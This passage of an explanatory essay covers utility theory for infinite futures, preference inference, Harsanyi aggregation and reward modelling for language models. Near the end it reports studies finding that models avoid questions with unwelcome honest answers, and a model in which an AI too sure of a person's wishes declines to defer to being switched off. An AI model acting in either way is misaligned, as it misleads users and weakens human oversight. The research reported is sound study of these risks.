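- Impartiality: if two generations swap their levels of welfare, the future is exactly as good as before.

Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that impartiality and Pareto conflict with continuity, as *Future-blindness and the product topology* (Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo, 2026) recalls. Continuity means that a slight enough change to a future can't reverse a strict preference. One version of the argument starts with a future in which the first generation gets one unit of welfare and everyone else gets nothing. By impartiality, this future is exactly as good as one in which the unit goes to the second generation, or the millionth. But the later the unit comes, the longer the future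 matches one in which nobody gets anything. If futures that match for long enough count as only slightly different, continuity implies that the future with the unit can't be better than the empty one, while Pareto implies that it is.

This version relies on a definition of "slightly different" that already favours the present. Andrade and colleagues prove that if someone's preferences are continuous in this sense, then whenever they prefer one future to another, there is a date beyond which improvements to the second future, however large, would not reverse that preference. They quote Lars-Gunnar Svensson, who wrote that with endless futures a continuity assumption "also reflects a value judgement".

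There is a stricter definition, on which two futures are close only if no generation's welfare differs much between them. A unit given to the millionth generation is then just as far from nothing as a unit given to the first, so the short argument fails. Diamond's conclusion still holds, because of a result that Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra published in 2003. They dropped continuity and showed that Pareto and impartiality are enough to rule out giving every endless future a number, with better futures getting higher ones. Their proof goes roughly as follows:

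1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, and match the first with generation 1, the second with generation 2, and so on.
2. For any number r between 0 and 1, let F(r) be the future in which a generation has welfare 1 if its fraction is below r, and 0 otherwise.
3. Raise one of the zeros in F(r) to 1. By Pareto the new future is better, so there is a gap between its number and the number for F(r).
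4. Take any larger number s. In F(s), every generation that has a 1 in F(r) still has it, and infinitely many others have one too. By swapping two generations if necessary, we can make the extra 1 from step 3 fall on one of these others. So F(s) is better than the improved version of F(r), and the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r.
5. Every r therefore has its own separate gap. This is impossible for the same reason that Ruth couldn't number her possible lives when friendship always came first: there are too few fractions to put one in every gap.

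This result also completes Diamond's argument. If welfare runs from 0 to 1 and the ranking is continuous in the stricter sense, every future is exactly as good as some future in which all generations have the same welfare. That level of welfare could serve as the future's number, but Basu and Mitra showed that no such numbers can exist.

If Ruth cares impartially about endless generations and obeys Pareto, no utility function can represent her ranking of these futures. She might still have a complete and transitive ranking, but nobody could describe it explicitly, so a government could never consult it. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) recounts how William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 confirmed a conjecture that proving such a ranking exists takes the axiom of choice or something like it.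 The axiom allows mathematicians to suppose that infinitely many choices have been made without giving a rule for making them.

Dubey and Laguzzi explicitly describe some complete rankings based on other ideas of fairness. One of these rankings gives priority to the worse off when two generations' interests conflict. If welfare can only be 0 or 1, the rule looks at the first generation whose welfare differs between two futures and ranks the future where that generation has 1 higher. The rule satisfies Pareto, but it isn't impartial, because it ranks giving a unit to the first generation above giving it to the second.

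### Ranking some futures or using infinite numbers

Ruth could give up completeness, for example by adopting the overtaking criterion. It ranks one future above another if, from some date onwards, its running total of welfare is always higher. Two units a year overtakes one unit a year immediately. One unit every year is also better than the same future with nothing in the first year, because the second future stays one unit behind for ever. But suppose one future gives a unit to every odd-numbered year and another gives a unit to every even-numbered year. The first goes ahead in each odd-numbered year and the second draws level a year later, so the criterion doesn't rank either above the other.

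Ord goes further and gives each endless future a value. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary number line to include infinite and infinitely small numbers. An endless list of ordinary numbers defines a hyperreal number, and Ord uses the list of a future's running totals. The list 1, 2, 3, … defines a number he calls ω (omega). It is larger than every ordinary number, but we can still add to it, double it and subtract from it.

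| Welfare in each year | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1, 3, 6, 10, … | ω(ω + 1)/2 |

Losing one unit of welfare in one year makes an infinitely valuable future worse by exactly one unit, and doubling everyone's welfare doubles the future's value. This is consistent with Basu and Mitra's result, which only rules out measuring the value of such futures with real numbers.

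The method gives arbitrary answers for some futures that alternate between good and bad years. Suppose the yearly values are 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on. The running totals are then 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, which are positive in odd years and negative in even ones. To say whether this future is good or bad, we have to decide whether the odd or the even positions count. The hyperreals require a decision like this for every possible set of positions, and no one can write all the decisions down. If we suppose that someone has made them, this future is either infinitely good or infinitely bad, depending on an arbitrary choice. Ord prefers to accept only comparisons that hold whichever decisions are made. These are the same comparisons that the overtaking criterion makes, so the method then assigns values to futures without adding any new rankings.

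Delay can also lower a future's value by an infinite amount. If an empty year comes before the future 1, 2, 3, 4, …, everyone's welfare arrives one year later and the value falls by ω. This looks like severe impatience. Ord replies that the delayed future is 0, 1, 2, 3, …, the same as the original with one unit taken from every year, which Pareto implies is worse. The reply is correct if only the amount of welfare in each year matters. Someone who cares about people rather than years could object that nobody in the delayed future has lost anything.

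The same objection arises with a future suggested by the physicist Freeman Dyson, in which a civilisation with limited energy has infinitely many years of experience by hibernating for longer and longer periods between equal periods of activity. Ord says that this future might be worth only about the logarithm of ω, an infinitely small fraction of its value without the hibernation. But the sleepers would have the same experiences in the same order, so it seems strange for a method that avoids discounting to make their lives so much less valuable because of the gaps.

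Some dependence on order is unavoidable. Suppose odd-numbered generations have welfare 1 and even-numbered ones have 0. If we may rearrange infinitely many generations at once, we can raise the second generation to 1 and leave every other generation as it was, because there are infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros. By Pareto, the new future is better than the old one, even though it only rearranges the same welfare levels. So nobody who accepts Pareto can be impartial about every rearrangement. Years come in a natural order, but to apply Ord's method to people scattered through an infinite space, we need a place to start counting, and our universe doesn't seem to have a special one.

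Ord admits that his values are also reckless about infinitely good futures. As with eternal life, Ruth would have to give up the continuity axiom for gambles, or allow infinitely small probabilities in it.

### Whether convenience is a reason

Discounting would remove most of these difficulties, and economists have often adopted it partly for that reason. Mintz-Woo notes that Tjalling Koopmans's axioms for ranking endless futures imply discounting. John Broome took this as a reason to reject Koopmans's continuity axiom. Ord similarly thinks it would be rash to change what we value in ordinary, finite cases out of fear that our values can't be made to work in infinite ones.

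Requiring a finite total doesn't determine how much to discount later welfare. If there is a limit to how good any single year can be, every constant discount rate above zero gives an endless future a finite total. A rate of a millionth of 1% a year would achieve this as well as 1.5% would, but the two would lead to very different decisions about people living in 500 years. If welfare could grow by 2% a year forever, even a 1.5% rate would give an infinite total.

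The kinds of discounting with the most moral support don't solve the problem either. Lloyd's weights level off above zero, and Mogensen's never fall below 1/500, so one unit of welfare a year forever still adds up to infinity. To make that total finite, the weights have to keep shrinking towards zero, and then one death today outweighs a billion deaths far enough in the future. Ruth may still prefer her earlier weekend, but she shouldn't accept that trade between other people's lives just to make a sum finite.

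## Inferring one person's utility function

Suppose Ruth has a utility function for her own life, even if she can't have one for endless futures. We got the 0.7 for sixty years with close friends by offering her gambles and assuming she chose well by her own standards. If she had misjudged the odds, or our first question had swayed her, the number would partly measure her mistake.

Anyone who infers wants from choices has to assume something about how the two are related. Economists who study revealed preferences usually assume that people choose what they most want. Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research that tries to infer what someone wants from their behavior, rely on the same assumption, although many allow for random errors.

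### Three explanations of a Saturday

Ruth visits friends on dry Saturdays and reads at home on wet ones. Here are three explanations, each with a set of values and a rule for acting on them:

| Explanation | Visit, dry | Read, dry | Visit, wet | Read, wet | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent chooser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Do whatever has the highest value |
| Anti-maximiser | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Do whatever has the lowest value |
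| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Visit if dry and read if wet, whatever the values |

All three predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and errors in arithmetic. An explanation fits the person's behaviour, π, if p(R) = π. But for any R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of values.

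More observation wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes we know what Ruth would do in every possible situation. The ambiguity matters more than the free choice of zero and unit on a utility scale. That choice never changes which option is best, but a helper who believed the second explanation would try to keep Ruth away from her friends when it was dry.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

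Scientists choose between theories that fit the same data partly by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any explanation of Ruth yields her behaviour as soon as we apply the planner to the values. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour.
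2. Each of the three explanations above needs only that program and a few extra lines, such as "give a value of 1 to whatever she does". They are therefore among the simplest explanations available.
3. An explanation that most people would find reasonable has to contain more. It must specify where Ruth goes wrong and by how much, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she would pay for wine and how far it shifts the price she would pay for chocolates.

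Even the assumption that Ruth chooses competently is a bad explanation in general, because it implies that she wanted every mistake she made, just as the twitching creature's utility function implies that the creature wanted every twitch.

The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do over the Allais choices. But simplicity would fail to identify Ruth's values even if the conjecture were false. If we take any reasonable explanation of her behaviour, reverse all the values in it, and make her planner pursue the opposite of whatever values it receives, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, so simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

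Someone could invent a programming language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know the right explanation first. Penalising slow programs does not help either, and neither does requiring the planner and the values to be equally complex. An explanation in which Ruth acts out of habit on some days and chooses competently on others could meet the equal-complexity requirement.

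### Assumptions that help

People seem to read each other's wants fairly well, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One is that we can learn what people want from how they reach a decision.

In one example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him and have concluded from his confidence that he will probably win. If we could read her reasoning as a computer program, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence. But we would need to know which parts of the program represented the cards, and the parts of a brain aren't labeled.

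Another assumption is that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested it on simulated agents that moved around a grid with seven good or bad squares. Some agents were short-sighted, some were overconfident and some discounted hyperbolically. A neural network had to learn both how the agents planned and what they valued. The team then measured how much of the available reward someone could collect by acting on the inferred values:

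| Method | Average share of reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that agents plan perfectly | 67% |
| Assume that agents plan well, with random slips | 80% |
| Learn how they plan, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% |
| Learn how they plan from tasks where their values are known | 90% |
| Learn how they plan, with no such starting point | 3% |

The last method best predicted the agents' next moves, though it learned almost nothing about their goals. For agents that planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves, compared with 64% for the method that started from near-perfect planning.

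We can learn more about a person's utility function if we make stronger assumptions about their mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) is about people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that the average loss from their mistakes shrinks toward zero over time, we can learn which option is best for them but not how much better it is. We can also learn how much better it is if their mistakes follow a known formula, in which they make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. In the usual formula, someone who picks thrillers over comedies 73% of the time values them 1 unit more if their consistency, β, is 1, but only half a unit more if β is 2, so the observer also needs a value for β from some other source.

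An observer can even learn more about rewards from an agent with a known bias than from a perfectly rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from its path which one is. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

However, even a mild error about how steeply someone discounts the future, or about what their actions lead to, can make the inferred values badly wrong, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose Ruth gives up a pleasure worth 1 unit today for a benefit forty years away. If she discounts at 3% a year, the benefit must be worth at least about 3.3 units to her when it comes, and if she discounts at 5%, at least about 7. Skalse and Abate also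 find that values inferred in one environment may not carry over to another, even when the assumptions are right.

Gaps in a person's preferences cause a different error. If Ruth can't rank law and music but repeatedly has to choose between them, she may choose law on some days and music on others. As *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out, this makes a fully rational person seem to make random mistakes. A system may still make this error if it is unsure which utility function she has, which Spizzirri distinguishes from being unsure whether she has one at all.

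Asking Ruth what she wants requires one more normative assumption, that her answers can be trusted, though few people would refuse to make it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes two hypothetical worlds that produce identical records of a person's life, although the person prefers a different action in each. Any method that uses only the records must give the same answers in both worlds, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. A reliable statement of the person's preference would settle which world it was. But a statement is also behaviour, and the anti-maximiser would say the opposite of what she wanted.

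### Building a function from partial preferences

Armstrong later proposed constructing a utility function from what goes on in a person's head. His starting point is the partial preference, a comparison between situations that differ in one respect while everything else stays the same, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor". The procedure has roughly four stages:

1. Collect Ruth's partial preferences and how strongly she holds them, including those she would form if someone asked her a short question. Long conversations don't count, because they might create the preference they were meant to discover.
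2. Extend each one into a ranking of all possible worlds in that one respect.
3. Put the rankings on a common scale, weight them and add them up.
4. Adjust the weights to fit her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

Suppose a job abroad would pay Ruth more but take her away from her friends. Her wish for money has a weight of 5 and her wish to be near her friends has a weight of 4, so she should go. But she also wishes she cared less about money. She should stay if that wish halves the weight on money, to 2.5, but still go if it lowers the weight by only a tenth, to 4.5. Ruth has never decided how much this wish should count, so whoever designs the procedure for inferring her utility function has to decide for her.

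The second stage also needs choices that Ruth hasn't made. Someone who prefers "natural" food may like it because it is usually healthy, traditional and clean to produce, and may never have considered food that is only one of these. Similarly, a critic of the proposal said that he valued happy experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong would give less weight to what people say about extreme situations, where their ordinary concepts may no longer apply. That is sensible, but whether Ruth's utility has an upper limit depends on her preferences in those situations.

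*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. Working through the example made Armstrong suspect there was a cleaner way to combine the preferences. He accepts that we construct the final function rather than discover it, and hopes that any reasonable version would at least avoid disasters. This is a much more modest aim than finding a function Ruth already had. Ruth might also object to the constructed function, since many people would reject any list of their "true" preferences that a machine gave them.

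### Which self's values count

Armstrong's procedure describes Ruth at roughly one moment, but people's values change. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that experience and social life continually reshape preferences, and that methods based on revealed preferences fail when someone's taste changes from rock to electronic music. We could keep a single function by treating listening to rock at twenty and at forty as different outcomes, but then we couldn't infer anything about what Ruth wants at forty from her choices at twenty.

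It is also hard to tell whether a person's tastes have changed or the person has discovered an existing preference. If Ruth watches comedies for years and then only thrillers, she may have come to like thrillers, in which case her earlier choices gave her what she wanted at the time. Or she may have always preferred thrillers without knowing it, in which case her earlier choices were mistakes.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some choices can't be made rationally in the usual way, because they change what a person values in ways she can't foresee. Paul's best-known example is becoming a parent. A woman can't know what having a child would be like for her until she has one, and she may then care about different things. Other parents could tell her how it turned out for them, but she might not respond as they did.

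Even if she could predict her future values, she would have to decide how much they should count now. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposed that people should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Leaving out Ruth's past selves, the numbers might look like this:

| Life | Ruth now | Ruth later |
|---|---|---|
| With a child | 4 | 9 |
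| Without a child | 7 | 7 |

If her present self gets a weight of w and her later self gets 1 − w, life with a child scores 9 − 5w and life without one scores 7, so she should have the child if w is less than 0.4. The calculation also assumes that the two selves' utilities share a scale, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't establish.

One objection is that this rewards people for becoming easy to please. A drug might make Ruth perfectly content to spend her life counting blades of grass. Her present self gives that life 0 and her later self would give it 10, so it scores 10 − 10w. If her present self gets less than a fifth of the weight, that life scores higher than both of the others. She could avoid this by giving less weight to selves that have little in common with her present one, but that would also count against becoming a parent, or any other change she might later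 be glad of.

### When the concepts fail

New knowledge can also show that the terms in a utility function don't fit some outcomes. Learning that penicillin was dangerous would change only the probabilities in Yudkowsky's program. But Ruth's utility function might have one entry for "I survive" and another for "I don't". Parfit argued that survival consists only of physical and psychological connections, which come in degrees. Suppose he convinces her, and surgeons then offer an operation that would preserve about 60% of her memories and character, a result that neither entry describes.

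Peter de Blanc analysed this problem for artificial agents in a 2011 paper on what he called ontological crises. An agent's utility function assigns values to the states in its model of the world, so the function may no longer apply when a better model replaces the old one. He proposed matching each new state to the old states that behave most like it, and using their utilities to value it. For Ruth, that might mean treating the operation as a 60% chance of surviving and a 40% chance of dying.

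This gives her an answer, but similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar value. She might decide that any continuation is as good as surviving, or that losing so many memories is as bad as death. Her old function doesn't support either view, because she formed it when she thought there was nothing between surviving and dying. She would have to make a new decision even if she had a perfect record of what she used to want.

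### Whether to force a fit

If Ruth's preferences still don't fit any utility function, we could adjust them until they do, or leave them as they are. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a discussion among people working on AI safety, argued for adjusting them because nobody can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences. On this view, a utility function that comes close may be a reasonable compromise. Others add that requiring consistency needn't rule out any good outcome, because a consistent ranking can put any acceptable world at the top.

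People may also welcome the correction. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) notes that people whose choices are circular often fully accept transitivity as a rule. It therefore recommends building the rule into the system, so that if Ruth prefers Leeds to Hull and Hull to York, the system records that she prefers Leeds to York without asking her. The Ohio experiment supports this for transitivity, but much less clearly for independence. Some people reject independence or continuity after years of thought, and a utility function fitted to their choices would replace their considered view with someone else's.

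The best argument against forcing a utility function onto inconsistent preferences came from another participant in the same discussion, who loves his children and likes chocolate. At any given moment he is much more likely to want a break from his children than to turn down chocolate, so his preference for chocolate is more consistent. But he would want an AI system to give priority to his love for his children. Someone has to decide which inconsistencies are lapses and which preferences matter most, and the axioms don't help with that.

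*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that preferences also leave out much of what values mean. A number can show how highly Ruth ranks a friendship without showing that she values its loyalty. She would need to know this if her circumstances or concepts changed.

The objections seem stronger if the function is supposed to replace everything else we know about a person. A consistent ranking can put any acceptable world at the top, but we have to know which worlds are acceptable before we can write the ranking, and much of that knowledge is in the person's inconsistent preferences. A fitted function may still be the best guide available when Ruth has to choose. She should also keep a record of her inconsistent preferences, because if the function ever ranked chocolate above her friends, she would need that record to work out what had gone wrong.

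## From many people's values to one moral goal

Suppose Ruth and everyone she knows had utility functions. A government choosing a policy for them, or an AI system acting on their behalf, would still need a way to combine those functions into one ranking. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that only one way of combining them meets a few mild-looking conditions.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed, finite group of people. It has three premises:

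- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the four axioms.
- The overall ranking, by how good prospects are morally, satisfies them too.
- Pareto: if a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking goes by the expected value of

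a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is a positive weight, and so on.

To see why, suppose the group is just Ann and Bob. By Pareto, two prospects that have the same expected utility for Ann and the same for Bob are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on those two numbers. Now suppose a coin toss decides between prospects P and Q. For both Ann and Bob, the toss's expected utility is halfway between those of P and Q. Because the overall ranking satisfies the axioms, the toss's overall value is halfway too, and the same reasoning applies to any other odds. Overall value must therefore be a linear function of the two expected utilities, meaning some multiple of Ann's plus some multiple of Bob's, perhaps with a constant added.

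The Pareto premise assumes more than it seems to. Suppose one prospect gives Ann and Bob both 1 if a coin lands heads and both 0 if it lands tails. Another gives Ann 1 and Bob 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each person has the same chances under both prospects, so the premise implies that the prospects are equally good. But the second is certain to leave one of them worse off than the other. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the premise.

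It also causes trouble when people disagree about the facts. Suppose a plan gives Ann 1 and Bob 0 if it rains, and the reverse if it stays dry, while a compromise gives each of them 0.7 either way. Ann is 90% sure of rain and Bob is 90% sure of a dry day, so both prefer the plan. Yet the plan produces a total of 1 whatever the weather, while the compromise produces 1.4. They both prefer the plan only because one of them is badly wrong about the weather. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) recalls that Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that a society can't satisfy both Pareto and expected utility theory when its members differ in both their probabilities and their tastes.

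### Whose unit counts

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose Ann scores policy X at 1 and policy Y at 0, while Bob scores X at 0 and Y at 0.6. With equal weights, X wins by 1 to 0.6. But doubling all of Bob's utilities changes none of his preferences, and then Y wins by 1.2 to 1. With the original scores, Y wins if Bob's weight is more than five thirds of Ann's.

Asking Ann and Bob more questions about gambles would not settle this, because each person's answers fix only their own scale. Greaves accepts the criticism that, even if each person's utility measures their well-being, the theorem supports only a weighted sum, whereas classical utilitarians wanted everyone to have the same weight.

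The problem can arise within one person. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* suggested treating someone with inconsistent preferences as a group of agents and combining their utility functions by Harsanyi's theorem. Ruth's income-heavy and music-heavy functions could belong to two such agents. But when we multiplied one function by ten, the better career changed, and the theorem doesn't determine which scale was right.

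### Whether the sum measures welfare

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which John Weymark later developed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities describe choices between gambles, and nothing in the theorem shows that they measure how well people's lives go. Suppose Ann and Bob are cautious, and the utility each assigns to an outcome is the square root of their welfare in it:

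| Outcome | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 |
| Equal | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |

Someone who adds up utilities prefers the equal outcome, while a classical utilitarian, who adds up welfare, prefers the unequal one. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities. Weymark added that the use of a sum depends partly on how we assign numbers to each person's outcomes, because with different numbers a more complicated formula gives the same overall ranking.

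Harsanyi replied that if we are going to use these utilities to choose policies anyway, refusing to call them welfare only disguises what we are doing. Greaves gives a better reply, which is that before decision theory existed, people who spoke of welfare had no exact scale in mind, so nothing made it true that Ann's gain from one improvement was precisely twice her gain from another. On this view, Harsanyi couldn't have confused his scale with the real scale of welfare, because there was none until he supplied it.

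Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, grant Sen that welfare has its own scale. They imagine an observer who already ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, and ask whether the observer can extend this ranking to gambles and still meet Harsanyi's conditions. The observer can't in the case above, because no weighted total of square roots ranks every outcome as total welfare does. They prove that when people's welfare levels can vary independently enough, the extension is possible only if welfare and utility are the same apart from the choice of zero and unit. This result answers Sen if utilitarians accept Harsanyi's conditions. A utilitarian who thinks Ann is too cautious for her own good might not accept them, because the Pareto condition would require deferring to her caution.

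How much this matters depends on what the sum is for. A planner who wants to give people what they prefer can include their caution, but one who wants their lives to go well has a reason to leave it out.

### A common scale

One way to fix the weights is to set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. If X and Y are the only outcomes, Ann scores them 1 and 0, Bob scores them 0 and 1, and the two tie. If we add an outcome Z that Bob likes even more, his score for Y may fall to 0.6, and X beats Y.

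Peitler and Schlag show that reasonable-looking axioms can support either counting Z or ignoring it if nobody can bring it about. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule for combining preferences can meet all of a short list of demands. One demand was that the ranking of the available options must not depend on which other options are available. Another was that it must not depend on what people think of unavailable options. Relaxing the first leads to a scale based on the available options, and relaxing the second leads to a scale based on every possible option.

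Both versions have faults. In an example that Peitler and Schlag take from David Pearce, one policy gives four healthy children 1,001 toys each but lets a fifth child die. The other gives the four 1,000 toys each, and the fifth recovers. If each child's scale covers only these two options, the first policy wins by four to one. The wider scale avoids this result because it includes outcomes in which the other children die, and compared with death, a toy is worth almost nothing. But someone must decide which outcomes count as possible, and if one person can imagine a fate far worse than anyone else's, all of that person's ordinary interests would count for less.

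*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) treats such scales as choices of a common unit. Roughly, we pick some change that everyone welcomes and count it as equally valuable to each person. Harsanyi's sum, the scale from worst to best, and a rule that multiplies people's gains are then all the same kind of sum with different units. Someone still has to make the moral choice of which unit to use, but this framing makes that choice easier to see.

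### Extrapolating what people would want

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI system should act on what he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. For example, someone might ask for penicillin for a sister without knowing that she is allergic to it. If they knew, they would want a different drug.

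Extrapolation would remove the false agreement between Ann and Bob about the weather, since both would know whether it was going to rain. Disagreements about values are harder to resolve. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates two hopes that people often treat as one. The first is that each person's values would settle into some utility function if that person had enough time and resources to reflect. The second, which was part of Yudkowsky's original idea, is that everyone's values would end up about the same. Ruth might reach a stable view of how much music matters without agreeing with her sister. Her view might also depend on which arguments she heard first, in which case even the first hope fails.

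Yudkowsky wanted the system to act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly and to hold back where they conflicted, where a person's own wishes contradicted each other, or where small differences in the extrapolation led to very different results. He also wanted it to be easier for people to block an action than to bring one about. If almost no wishes converged, the system would do very little, and its designers would need another plan.

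Holding back when people disagree is a sensible precaution against imposing one group's values on everyone, but it isn't always neutral. If extrapolated humanity is split over how much people in 2200 matter, the system doesn't act and emissions continue. The designers must also decide how far to extrapolate and how much agreement is enough, and these choices would affect the outcome just as Harsanyi's weights do.

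### Learning a goal from comparisons

Developers of language models, the AI systems that generate text, already use something like a utility function. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such choices they build a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The usual formula for the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B is

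1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is an answer's score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

The formula assumes that one number per answer is enough to represent everyone's preferences. Suppose 60 people out of 100 would always choose A and the other 40 would always choose B. The reward model learns to score A about 0.4 higher than B. It would learn the same gap if all 100 people slightly preferred A and each chose it 60% of the time, so the scores don't show whether two groups are in conflict or everyone shares a slight preference.

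Forcing people to choose also hides the gaps in their preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that this can make them look error-prone, as Ruth did when she had to keep choosing between law and music. In the paper's model, an AI system can act at once or defer to a person, who may switch it off. If the person is fully rational, the system always has reason to defer. If it models the person as error-prone and is too certain about what they want, it may not defer. So a questionnaire with no "I can't compare these" option could lead a system to defer to people less than it should.

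Asking people about one choice at a time can also miss some of their values. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people who want an automated rule to treat groups proportionately. For example, a self-driving car might sometimes have to endanger pedestrians from one of two neighbourhoods, and Ruth might want the risk shared equally. If we ask her about a single accident, she has no preference. A system that treats her as indifferent may then choose the same neighbourhood every time, so that its residents bear all the risk. Flanigan and Si prove that single comparisons can't detect some values of this kind, even when the system accounts for the possibility that people hold them.

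They also consider dilemmas such as saving one's mother or a thousand strangers, where a person may have strong reasons on both sides and be unable to choose. In their simulations, letting simulated people report such conflicts considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. The answer "I can't decide" is informative because it shows that the competing reasons are both strong. But real people, unlike the simulated ones, may not always know when they are undecided.

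### Whether language models have utility functions

Training a model with a single score doesn't show that the model's own choices fit a single score. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs drawn from 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked about each pair in both orders, then fitted an average utility to each outcome and an amount of random variation around it. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

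Some of the fitted values were alarming, such as those for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But such figures depend heavily on how the question is asked. A critic who reworded it found much weaker preferences between nationalities, and Mazeika later said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. This resembles the case of the students whose prices for wine followed their social security numbers. The model's choices may have been orderly without reflecting stable preferences.

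Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choices less hypothetical by having 20 models carry out whichever task they picked. Again, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. The fitted scores imply that, other things equal, they would choose such a question only about one time in seven. This is worrying in a system meant to help people, and its developers presumably didn't intend it.

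The newest study, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), found evidence against a single ranking. It repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model had one ranking, with the same kind of noise for every item, and picked A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it should pick A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule too often to fit such a ranking. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings, with each answer drawn from one of them, often predicted the choices better.

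This is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues than it seems. They allowed some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others, and that alone can break the rule without producing any circles. Several rankings also needn't mean several sets of values. It took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to explain the answers of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, about city populations, where only one ranking is correct. Gemma 4 31B, the model whose answers to the moral dilemmas fit just one ranking, also gave answers that fit just one on each of the factual tasks. So some of the apparent pluralism is probably ignorance or confusion, and it may shrink as models improve.

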